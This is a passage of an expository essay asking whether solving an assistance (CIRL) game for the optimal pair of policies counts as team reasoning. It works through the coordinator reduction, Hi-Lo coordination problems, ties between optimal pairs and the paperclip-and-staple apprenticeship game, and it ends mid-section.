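# Is solving an assistance game for the best pair of policies a form of team reasoning?

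## Assistance games and the question "What should we do?"

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work toward the same goal when only the person knows what the goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), introduced the model, and researchers now use "assistance game" and "CIRL game" interchangeably. To find the best behaviour for both players, researchers imagine a single planner, the coordinator, who chooses both players' policies at once.

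Team reasoning is a theory from economics and philosophy about how people cooperate. Someone who team reasons asks which combination of actions would be best for the group, then does her part in it. The coordinator's calculation looks much like this, but it could be either team reasoning or only a convenient way to compute an answer. The literatures on assistance games and team reasoning developed separately, and no published paper seems to interpret the coordinator's calculation as team reasoning, so any comparison has to be inferred from separate work on each subject.

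### The game

Inverse reinforcement learning, from which the model takes its longer name, is a family of methods for inferring the reward that someone is pursuing from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in it as a recipe for helpful machines. A robot that watched people in the morning might end up pursuing coffee for itself, when the point is for the person to have coffee. The methods also assume that the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, which rules out teaching. Their remedy was to make the person and the robot players in one game with one reward. A CIRL game has these parts:

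- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ comes next when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s;
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ, which only the human observes;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, a single number that both players receive;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ that both players know;
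- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Chance draws the starting state and θ from the prior, and the human sees θ. At every step both players observe the state, act, observe each other's action and collect the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a variant in which the human moves first in each step and the robot sees her move before it acts.

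A policy is a rule that fixes what a player does after each possible history of observations. The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ and the robot's policy πᴿ cannot. The worth of a pair of policies is its expected reward, the average over everything that chance might do:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The pair of policies with the highest J is the optimal joint policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a pair of policies a "team strategy", though they define it without reference to how either player reasons.

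Suppose that each morning a person wants tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2. She can press a button beside her bed or one across the room, and the robot, which observes only the press, brings tea or coffee. Both players get a reward of 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, minus 0.2 if she walks across the room. Here θ is the drink she wants, and her policy assigns a button to each drink. If she presses the near button for tea and the far one for coffee, and the robot brings the matching drink, the drink is always right and she walks on one morning in five on average. The expected reward is therefore 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. No pair of policies does better, because the robot can be right every time only if she uses both buttons, and with this pair she walks only for the rarer drink.

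The robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ. It starts at the prior and changes by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a goal proportional to the old probability times the chance that the human, with that goal, would have acted as she did. If she presses the near button on 90 per cent of tea mornings and 40 per cent of coffee mornings, a near press raises the robot's belief in tea from 0.8 to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The same press makes the robot certain of tea under the strict code above, and certain of coffee under the opposite code. What the robot learns from an action therefore depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with other goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac single this out as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

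A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem over time for one agent who cannot see the whole state. The agent uses observations to maintain a belief about the hidden part and acts on that belief. If the human's policy were fixed and known, the robot would face a POMDP with the human as part of the environment, and some earlier work on machine assistance modeled her that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her as an actor in the problem because only an actor has an incentive to teach the robot.

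The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the underlying difference by contrasting kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and footing determine what will happen to it. The person may see the kick coming, so the kicker has to consider what the person expects. An assistance game is cooperative, but each player's best action still depends on what the other expects.

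Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing the optimal joint policy from "solving" the game. The optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human observed θ, whereas an actual robot has to cope with uncertainty about what the person will do. In a footnote, they also defer the case where several pairs tie for best. Ten years later, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, still describe coordination as a fundamental challenge, even though the players' interests never conflict. The human and robot start without a common language, and the human's actions have to both earn reward and convey information.

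### Why best replies do not settle it

A player's best reply is the choice that does best for her against a given choice by the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) repeats von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for why equilibria matter. If only one combination were rational, each player could foresee the other's choice, and a rational player would then depart from her own part unless it was a best reply. A uniquely rational combination must therefore be an equilibrium. The argument does not show that every equilibrium is sensible, or that players can tell which one to aim for.

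The simplest illustration is a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players choose High or Low without communicating. Each cell of the table lists Player 1's payoff first. The numbers are from Gold's *Team Reasoning*, a handbook chapter on the theory.

| | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (High, High) and (Low, Low) are equilibria. If a player assigns probability p to the other choosing High, her expected payoff is 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is her best reply if p is above one third and Low is her best reply if p is below it. The game does not determine p, so best-reply reasoning establishes only that each player has reason to choose High if she expects the other to choose it, and likewise for Low.

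Most people find this hard to believe, and nearly everyone who plays the game chooses High. Gold and Colman reject one attempt to justify that choice, which says that Player 1, knowing nothing about Player 2's choice, should treat it as an even chance. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and Low of one half. But if this argument were sound, Player 2 could follow it too and would choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption of an even chance. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the main theorists of equilibrium selection, tried adding an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone whenever there is one. This is close to assuming the answer. They regarded the axiom as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

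The drinks game has the same difficulty when we compare policies instead of single actions. The person could press the far button for tea and the near one for coffee, and the robot could read the buttons that way. She would then cross the room four mornings in five, and the expected reward would fall to 0.84. Yet neither player can do better by switching codes alone, because she would then get the wrong drink every morning. The expected reward would be −0.04 or −0.16, depending on who follows which code. So an assistance game can have a single optimal joint policy and still contain a Hi-Lo problem. Even if both players know the prior and the reward function, best replies alone give neither a reason to expect the other to use the better code.

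### Reasoning as a member of a team

The economist Robert Sugden first set out his theory of team reasoning in 1993, in *Thinking as a Team*. The game theorist Michael Bacharach separately developed a version. Bacharach (1999) describes an agent who computes the combination of actions that scores best on the team's objective and then does her own part in it. He published the book *Beyond Individual Choice* in 2006. Both men had forerunners in moral philosophy. David Hodgson used Hi-Lo in 1967 to argue that following the best rules is different from choosing the best act each time, and Donald Regan built a theory of cooperative utilitarianism in 1980.

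Standard game theory has each player ask "What should I do?" Team reasoning adds the question "What should we do?" Some critics suspected that this was ordinary reasoning with unusual preferences, or else not reasoning at all. To meet the suspicion, Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, wrote team reasoning out as an inference from explicit premises. Their schema for an individual member, with G for the group, U for its objective and X for a profile (a list of actions, one for each member), runs roughly as follows:

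1. I belong to G.
2. It is common knowledge in G that every member identifies with G.
3. It is common knowledge in G that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in G that X, and no other profile, gives U its highest value.

Conclusion: I should choose my component of X.

Membership in the group G does little more than let the reasoner infer what she should do from what G should do.

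Identification matters much more. In Gold and Sugden's sense, a person identifies with a group when she conceives of it as a unit of agency, a single entity pursuing a single objective. Common knowledge of this means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Strangers would find this condition hard to meet, and Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when she lacks common knowledge.

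The premise about U gives the group a goal. In Hi-Lo the players have equal payoffs, so U can be that common payoff. Where interests conflict, theorists disagree about how to construct U. A CIRL game avoids this disagreement because J is the obvious candidate, but it matters that U is J and not the reward for one particular θ. On a coffee morning, the person would be better off under the code with the lower J, which would let her press the near button. The code with the higher J is better for the pair only when all the mornings are counted together, and this is the only standard the robot can apply, because it does not know θ.

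Finally, X has to be the only best profile. When two profiles tie, the schema yields no conclusion, and Gold and Sugden do not say what a team reasoner should do then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the same question open in their footnote. If the walk across the room did not lower the payoff, both codes in the drinks game would be worth 1, and neither the schema nor the calculation of J could be used to choose between them.

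In Hi-Lo, the schema's X is (High, High), and each player reaches the unconditional conclusion "I should choose High". Each player can also see that the same premises lead the other to the same conclusion, so she can believe the other will choose High without making a separate prediction. When G has only one member, the schema reduces to ordinary individual reasoning.

The theory shows what a person who identifies with a group should do, but not whether she should identify with it, and its defenders accept this limit. Gold reports that neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks anyone can choose on instrumental grounds to become a team reasoner. Bacharach regarded identification as a psychological process, while Sugden regarded it as a choice. On his view, a person can't assess that choice by how well it serves her goals, because goals always belong to some agent and she is choosing which agent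 that should be.

### Changing payoffs and changing agents

The premise about identification adds an agency transformation, which changes who decides from "I" to "we". One objection is that no "we" is needed, because players might cooperate if each cared enough about the other. That would be a payoff transformation, in which the same individuals decide but with different payoffs.

Gold and Sugden show the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 and mutual defection 6, while a lone defector gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. If each player cares only about the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 8, mutual defection 6, and a lone defection 5. A player then no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator,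 but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the game has become a variant of Hi-Lo. Reweighting the payoffs in this way doesn't change Hi-Lo itself. Gold and Colman give each player a weight λ on her own payoff and 1 − λ on the other's, but the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so the table stays the same whatever λ is.

Payoff transformation can do nothing more in a CIRL game, because the robot already receives the human's reward. Making the robot more devoted to the human would not change the 0.96 or the 0.84. So the shared reward that makes these games cooperative cannot by itself show that anyone in them team reasons.

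*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) defines a team reasoning equilibrium as any profile that maximises the team's utility function. This definition would settle the question, since every optimal joint policy would qualify, however the players came to follow it. The paper also objects that team reasoning is too general, because a theorist can devise a team utility function to justify any outcome that nobody could improve on without a loss to someone else. The objection has some force against a definition by outcome, but less against Gold and Sugden's account, in which team reasoning is a way of getting from premises to an action. Their account also does not exclude machines from the start. Philosophers often take reasoning to mean conscious deliberation, but Gold points out that decision theorists normally do not.

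### Four questions for each case

Two players can carry out the same optimal joint policy for different reasons, so comparing them with team reasoning requires examining how they arrived at it. Four questions help with this, though the answers may support different conclusions.

1. Who works out the best pair? It could be the human, the robot, each of them separately, or a designer outside the game who installs the result. In the schema, the member does the work herself.
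2. Does a player's own reasoning run from "this pair is best for us" to "I do my part"? A robot that presumes the better code and brings tea because tea is the best reply to a near press has acted correctly without taking that route.
3. Does the player treat the pair as one unit of agency, or merely share its payoff? Every CIRL game provides the shared payoff. Evidence of anything more has to come from how the player represents the problem, for instance whether it evaluates whole pairs of policies or only its own options against a prediction of the other's behaviour.
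4. What grounds the belief that the other will do its part? In the simple schema the ground is common knowledge. It might also be a record of past behaviour, or an assumption that a programmer wrote in. Sugden ties this belief to membership itself: in a passage from 2000 that appears in the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?*, to take oneself to be a member of a team is to reason in this way while holding certain beliefs about whether the others do so too.

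## The coordinator that chooses both players' policies

The optimal joint policy in the drinks game was easy to find because there were so few pairs to compare. In a longer game, a policy has to cover every possible history, and there are soon too many pairs to search. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled this by replacing the two players with one imaginary planner. This is the step in their paper that looks most like asking "What should we do?", so the four questions apply to it first.

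### From two players to one planner

CIRL games belong to a larger class of problems called decentralized POMDPs, in which several agents share a reward but each must act on its own observations. Researchers usually compute all the policies together in advance, and the agents then carry them out separately. This computation is very hard, because decentralized POMDPs are NEXP-complete and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that builds on the 2016 paper, traces the difficulty to the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. One agent's best action depends on what the others have seen, which it can only estimate, while they are estimating what it has seen.

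The way around this comes from control engineering. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, studied systems such as sensor networks and smart grids, where several controllers act on different information. Engineers already had two general methods for choosing the controllers' strategies. In the person-by-person method, they improve one controller's strategy while holding the others fixed, and repeat this for each controller until none can do better by changing alone. This is best-reply reasoning, and it doesn't in general reach the best combination of strategies. In the designer's method, they choose all the strategies together before anything happens.

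Nayyar and colleagues introduced a third method, in which a coordinator sees only what all the controllers know in common. At each step, the coordinator gives every controller a rule that assigns an action to each private observation the controller might have made.

They illustrate how this reduces the search with two controllers who both see a shared signal and each see a private one, then choose between two actions. Each signal has two possible values, so a full strategy needs an action for each of the four combinations of signals. Each controller therefore has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator looks at the shared signal first, so each controller then needs only a rule for its private signal. There are four such rules, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal. The coordinator therefore compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs and finds the same optimum.

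In a CIRL game, the common information is the history of states and of both players' actions. The only private information is θ, which the human sees at the start. At each step the coordinator therefore chooses two things:

- a decision rule δ for the human, which assigns an action in Aᴴ to every possible value of θ;
- a single action aᴿ for the robot, which has no private information for a rule to work on.

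*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives an example in which a person and a robot prepare a meal. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot doesn't know which. The coordinator could choose "the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup; the robot prepares bread". Bacharach's theory of team reasoning also allows plans that contain rules like this, which map signals to actions.

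The human then applies the rule to the θ she has seen, and both players act. Everyone observes both actions, and the coordinator updates its belief b about θ by Bayes' rule. If the rule was δ and the human did aᴴ, the new belief is

b′(θ) = b(θ) · 1[δ(θ) = aᴴ] / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) · 1[δ(θ′) = aᴴ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In other words, the coordinator rules out every θ for which the rule would have produced a different action and rescales the rest. The robot's action can change the state of the world, but it carries no news about θ because it depended only on common information. Nor does the robot get to use the reward as a clue. In the reduced problem, the human's actions are the only evidence about θ.

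What remains is a POMDP with one decision-maker. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the value of being in state s with belief b satisfies

V(s, b) = max over (δ, aᴿ) of Σ_θ b(θ) [ R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ) V(s′, b′) ]

The first term in the square brackets is the immediate reward. The second is the value of continuing from the new state with the new belief. Because of this second term, a rule with a lower immediate reward can still be the best one. If the rule assigns different actions to different values of θ, b′ is more informative and later actions are worth more.

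### Why the reduction holds

Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that for any CIRL game there is a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states in which, for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same sum of discounted rewards. In a general decentralized POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include every agent's private history of observations, which keeps growing. In a CIRL game, the only private information it has to include is θ, which never changes.

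Hadfield-Menell proves the theorem in the thesis by showing that the coordinator can simulate any pair of policies and that the two players can simulate any coordinator. The coordinator sees everything the robot sees, so it can run the robot's policy and prescribe the resulting action. The human's action also depends on θ, which the coordinator doesn't see, so it runs her policy once for each value of θ. The resulting list of actions is a decision rule, δ(θ) = πᴴ(h, θ), where h is the history so far. In the other direction, both players simulate the coordinator. The robot performs the action prescribed for it, and the human applies the prescribed rule to the θ she has seen. Without this second half of the proof, the solution of the POMDP might be a plan that no two separate players could carry out. Nayyar and colleagues prove both halves for their more general model.

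It follows, as Corollary 1 states, that in some optimal pair of policies the players' actions depend only on the current state and the robot's belief, except that the human's also depend on θ. In any POMDP, the decision-maker can act optimally using only its current belief. Here the coordinator's belief is the same as the robot's, because the robot knows exactly the common information. The human can also keep track of this belief, since she has observed the same history.

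The corollary lets the robot forget the history and track only the state and its belief about the person's goal, but this is safe only if she follows her half of the plan. Nayyar and colleagues point out that results of this form describe all the strategies jointly and can't be proved by the person-by-person method. If one controller uses the whole common history, another may need the whole history to predict it. Suppose, for example, that the person reverses the meaning of her signals each time the robot makes a mistake. A robot that stored only the state and its belief about her goal wouldn't know which meaning currently applied.

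The coordinator doesn't need to know θ because it chooses what the human would do for each possible θ, weighing the consequences by b(θ). She then follows the part of the plan that applies to the actual θ. If the coordinator used the actual θ to choose the plan, it would be solving a different problem. It could suit the robot's action to the goal at once, but the robot would need information it doesn't have to follow that plan.

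The reduction gives the coordinator a very large number of options at every step, which Malik and colleagues calculate as |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|. In the cooking game, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, so two recipes give 4² · 4 = 64 options and ten give more than four million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem might still be very challenging, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that POMDP planning is too burdensome for the method to be practical. Later solvers, however, avoid listing all the human's rules.

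### A game with two buttons

A small game illustrates the whole procedure. The human has goal 1 with probability 0.6 and goal 2 with probability 0.4. She presses button x, which is worth 1 to both players, or button y, which is worth nothing. The robot sees which button she pressed, then serves goal 1, serves goal 2, or takes a safe option. Serving a goal is worth 10 if it is the human's goal and 0 if it isn't, while the safe option is worth 7.5 in either case. Joint policies in this game take the form that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use, with one map from the human's goals to her actions and another from her actions to the robot's.

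The human has four decision rules, since each of two goals can go with either of two buttons. The robot has nine policies, since it can respond to each of two presses in three ways. An exhaustive search would evaluate 36 pairs, but the coordinator can work backwards instead. Let b be the probability of goal 1 after the press. Serving goal 1 is worth 10b, serving goal 2 is worth 10(1 − b), and the safe option is worth 7.5. So the safe option is best when b is between 0.25 and 0.75, and outside that range the robot should serve the more likely goal.

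If the human presses x for goal 1 and y for goal 2, her press reveals the goal, so b becomes 1 or 0 and the robot earns 10 either way. She also earns 1 for pressing x, which she does only when she has goal 1, so the expected total is 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.6. Under the reverse rule, the robot still earns 10, but she presses x only for goal 2, so the expected total is 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4. If she always presses the same button, the press reveals nothing and b stays at 0.6. Serving goal 1 is then worth 6 and serving goal 2 is worth 4, so the robot takes the safe action, which is worth 7.5.

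| Human's decision rule | Robot's best reply | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| x for goal 1, y for goal 2 | Goal 1 after x, goal 2 after y | 10.6 |
| y for goal 1, x for goal 2 | Goal 2 after x, goal 1 after y | 10.4 |
| Always x | Safe option | 8.5 |
| Always y | Safe option | 7.5 |

The coordinator picks the first row. Randomizing wouldn't help the human, because against any fixed robot policy, the value of a random mixture of rules is a weighted average of the values of those rules.

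On its own, x is always the best press. But when the human wants goal 2, the plan has her give up 1 by not pressing x, so that the robot can earn 10 instead of 7.5. This happens 40 per cent of the time, so she gives up 0.4 on average. That is also all the pair loses from the robot not knowing the goal, because if both players could see it, she would always press x, the robot would always serve the right goal, and the pair would get 11. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about paperclips and staples to prove that such a sacrifice can also be a best reply.

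### Instructions and conclusions

The coordinator's calculation has a lot in common with the schema of team reasoning. The coordinator ranks whole pairs of policies by a single number, J, just as the schema ranks whole profiles by U. Neither compares one player's options against a prediction of what the other will do. In the button game, both would pick the same profile, the first row of the table. The calculation could supply the schema's premise that a particular profile uniquely maximizes U.

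The resemblance is closer in a second version of the schema, which Gold and Sugden write from the group's viewpoint. Its conclusion is "Each of us should choose her component" of the best profile. To explain what it would mean for people to reason as a group, they imagine an open meeting where someone announces each premise, everyone acknowledges it, and everyone then acknowledges the conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the players coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ, which is easy to picture as such a meeting. The timing matters, as it did on coffee mornings in the drinks game, because a human who already knew that she had goal 2 would argue for the reverse code, which would give her 11 instead of 10.

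But the coordinator is separate from the two players, not a meeting of them. Nayyar and colleagues describe their coordinated system as a coordinator together with "passive controllers", which apply the rules they receive. A team reasoner is a member of the group and reaches a conclusion about herself, "I should choose my component", whereas the coordinator instructs somebody else. A player can follow the instruction without any view about what is best for the pair. The human could apply "x for goal 1, y for goal 2" without knowing how the robot responds to the press.

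Nayyar and colleagues come close to this point when they describe the older designer's method as taking "the viewpoint of the collective team", which they treat as equivalent to the viewpoint of a system designer. The two viewpoints are equivalent for finding the optimum, since a team and its designer maximise the same function over the same strategies. But they are different in the theory of team reasoning, because a designer can work out what is best for a team without belonging to it or identifying with it.

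The coordinator's own reasoning fits the schema best when the group has a single member. It has one objective, one set of options and nobody else to rely on. Its options are rules for two other parties, but choosing the best of them is ordinary individual reasoning. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) describes several competing teams and gives each a "fictitious" coordinator who "instructs" the team's members how to use their private information. The game among teams then becomes a game among individual players, each of them a coordinator. The mathematics therefore treats each team as one agent. But group identification has to come from the members, and the members of these teams don't decide whether they are treated as one agent.

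The simulation proof is much closer to team reasoning, because the robot and the human each run the coordinator's calculation themselves, find the best pair and perform their own half. If a real robot did this, the answer to the first question would be that each player works out the best pair separately. The answer to the second would be at least a partial yes, because the robot would get its action from the value of the pair. The robot has all the information it needs to do this, since it knows everything the coordinator knows.

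The proof shows only that the players could act this way, and it gives neither of them a reason to. It would hold equally well for a robot that never compared pairs of policies and just followed a stored table with the entries "after x, serve goal 1" and "after y, serve goal 2". With a human who used the better code, this robot would earn 10.6, the same as a robot that did compare pairs. Only the robot that compared pairs would have reasoned from "this pair is best" to "this is my part", and it would still need grounds for expecting the human to do her part.

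Nayyar and colleagues' reasoning sounds much like Gold and Sugden's. Sharing data creates common knowledge among the controllers, and beliefs based on it have to agree. A controller can't predict exactly what another will do, but it can know the exact rule by which the other turns private information into action. This is reasonable in an engineered network, because the engineer who installs one controller's rule also installs the others'. The players in a CIRL game have common knowledge of the prior and the history. The method also assumes common knowledge that the human follows the coordinator's rule, but nothing in the definition of the game guarantees this.

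### When two pairs tie

The difference between instructing and inferring is greatest when there is no single best pair. If x were worth nothing in the button game, like y, both codes would be worth exactly 10. The coordinator could then take whichever comes first in its list and send the human and robot matching halves.

Two players who reason separately can each establish that either code would be optimal, but neither can deduce which one the other will use. If they choose different codes, the robot serves the wrong goal every time and they get nothing. If each picks a code by tossing a coin, they match half the time and the expected value is 5. They would do better if the robot ignored the buttons and took the safe 7.5. So two players who correctly calculate that the best pair is worth 10 can still end up worse off than if they hadn't tried to communicate.

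The schema doesn't help, since it requires a unique best profile. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, likewise note that reasoning about what "we" should do may select more than one profile. They propose a measure of a team's interests, and they have to treat coordination as a further problem in games where that measure yields several solutions.

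Ties like this can also arise without worthless buttons. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell describes a game in which a person shows a robot a route across a map, and the robot must later choose between a version of the map with lava and one without. The person is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it by the same amount. She has at least two equally good routes to demonstrate, so she can use her choice as a code, with one route meaning "choose lava" and another meaning "avoid it". Hadfield-Menell adds that one can easily construct several optimal pairs of policies in which the robot interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways. Each pair is perfect if both players adopt it, but the result can be disastrous if they follow different pairs.

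Both players could use the same tie-breaking rule, such as "take the first pair in alphabetical order". Two copies of one program would then choose the same pair. But a designer or a convention would have to supply the rule, because J ranks the tied pairs equally. And a human who has never seen the list of pairs can't know which one comes first.

### What the 2016 authors thought they had shown

The button game helps show why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wouldn't call computing an optimal pair "solving" the game, and how much a robot's uncertainty about the human's strategy matters. Under the original payoffs, the better code is worth 10.6 and the reverse 10.4. If the robot assigns probability q to the human using the better code and 1 − q to her using the reverse, then after she presses x, the probability of goal 1 is 0.6q / (0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)). Serving goal 1 beats the safe option only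 if this probability exceeds 0.75, which requires q above two thirds. After she presses y, serving goal 2 requires q above about 0.82. A robot that is 70 per cent sure of the code should therefore serve goal 1 after x and take the safe option after y. The coordinator would never prescribe this policy, because it chose the human's rule itself and so sets q to 1.

In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that optimal pairs are "only part of the story". The centralized computation assumes that someone can program both actors to follow one coordination policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They still thought the computation might help in training people to be better teachers. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell puts the objection more directly: nobody can plan for the human, whose behaviour can at best be influenced indirectly. Researchers on decentralized POMDPs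 mostly assume that the agents will act separately but that someone can plan for all of them together. Hadfield-Menell argues that in assistance games the planning often has to be separate too.

This falls some way short of a theory of team reasoning. The 2016 paper treats the joint calculation as a theoretical tool and a source of new algorithms, and doesn't suggest that either player reasons as a member of a group. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because it leaves for future research the problem of how two independent actors arrive at policies that are "mutual best responses". Two policies can meet that condition without being the best pair, which is what the coordinator finds. In the button game, the reverse code meets it with a score of 10.4, just as the worse code did in the drinks game. So does a pair of policies with no communication, in which the human always presses x and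 the robot always takes the safe option, for a score of 8.5. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, because the robot ignores what the human presses and her press never varies.

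## The paperclip and staple game: how far individual best replies go

Two independent players might arrive at mutual best replies by taking turns, each choosing a best reply to the other's latest policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper contains a small game in which this procedure finds the optimal joint policy after one reply from each player. The game also has a worse pair of policies that are best replies to each other, which the paper doesn't discuss.

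### From the expert to the best pair

A person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. She goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an apprenticeship game because the robot first learns from the person and then acts without her.

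The reward is linear in θ, so the robot's best choice depends only on the average value of θ under its belief. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should therefore make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose first that the person ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most to her. Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes this, and the paper calls it "demonstration by expert". She makes two staples when θ is below one half and two paperclips when it is above. At exactly one half, her three options are equally good, and the paper has her make one of each. After seeing two staples, the robot knows only that θ is below one half, so m is 1/4 and its best reply is to make 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing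 two paperclips, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

The person can now reply to this robot. Her two items determine what the pair makes in total: 92 staples, 92 paperclips or 51 of each. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 92θ and 51 respectively. She should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446), where 92(1 − θ) = 51, and 51/92 (about 0.554), where 92θ = 51. At θ = 0.49, for example, her one of each is worth 0.02 less than two staples, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

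This example proves the paper's Theorem 3, that br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ in some apprenticeship games, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the other player's best reply to π. In these games, if the robot assumes the person is following the expert's policy, the person has a reason to follow a different one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly, even when other demonstrations would earn more immediate reward.

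After the person's reply, the robot has no reason to change its policy. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, so the robot's best reply is still to make staples. One of each still means that θ averages one half. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium. They are also the optimal joint policy, as one can check by pairing each of the robot's 27 possible policies with the person's best reply to it.

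The paper gives the thresholds but no expected values, which are easy to calculate. With the expert, the pair gets 92(1 − θ) when θ is below one half. The average of 1 − θ over that range is 3/4, so the expected reward is 69.00. It is also 69.00 when θ is above one half. The person's reply changes the outcome only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, where it raises the reward by 2.5 on average. Since θ falls in that range with probability 10/92, the gain is about 0.27 and the optimal pair of policies earns 69.27. If the robot could see θ, the reward would be 69.28, so the robot learns nearly everything it needs from her two items.

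However, an expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly one half, which has probability zero. The robot's response to one of each therefore doesn't affect its expected reward against an expert, so a best reply can include any response to it. If the robot responded with 90 paperclips, the person would have no reason to make one of each, and the pair's expected reward would stay at 69.00. The paper avoids this by having the robot infer that θ is one half. This inference is sensible because a person who sometimes made mistakes would be about as likely to make one of each when θ is just below one half as when it is just above. But the robot can choose a best reply without making this inference.

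### The same step on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the person's half of this procedure in a larger game. During a learning phase, a simulated human steers a robot from the middle of a grid. The robot then starts from a random square and moves by itself. The reward for a square depends on its distance from several fixed points, whose locations both players know. Only the human knows the weight of each point, which can be negative.

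The robot estimated the weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes people mostly choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones. In one condition, the simulated human was an expert who collected as much reward as she could during the demonstration. In the other, an algorithm chose an instructive route for her. It calculated which map features the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with her weights, then looked for a single route that came close to this average and still earned a good reward. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, while the instructive route visits both good areas.

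The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. The other two measures were the difference between the estimated and true rewards and the difference between the behaviours they implied. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures with both numbers of features, and the differences were highly significant. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features.

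No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would teach this way. The simulated human knew which algorithm the robot was using and replied to it, while the robot assumed that its teacher was a slightly unreliable expert. The experiment shows that replying to a known robot can be very useful, but it can't show how the two would settle on one way of interpreting demonstrations, because the experimenters had already fixed the robot's interpretation.

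A follow-up varied how close to perfect the robot expected its teacher to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection learns less than it could, because many different weights have the same best route, so the teacher has no way to show which weights are correct.

### The reversed code

In the office-supplies game, suppose the person makes paperclips to show that she prefers staples, and the robot interprets her choice that way. Two paperclips followed by 90 staples are worth 90 − 88θ, and two staples followed by 90 paperclips are worth 2 + 88θ. Making one of each is still worth 51 in total, so she now chooses that option when θ is between 39/88 and 49/88.

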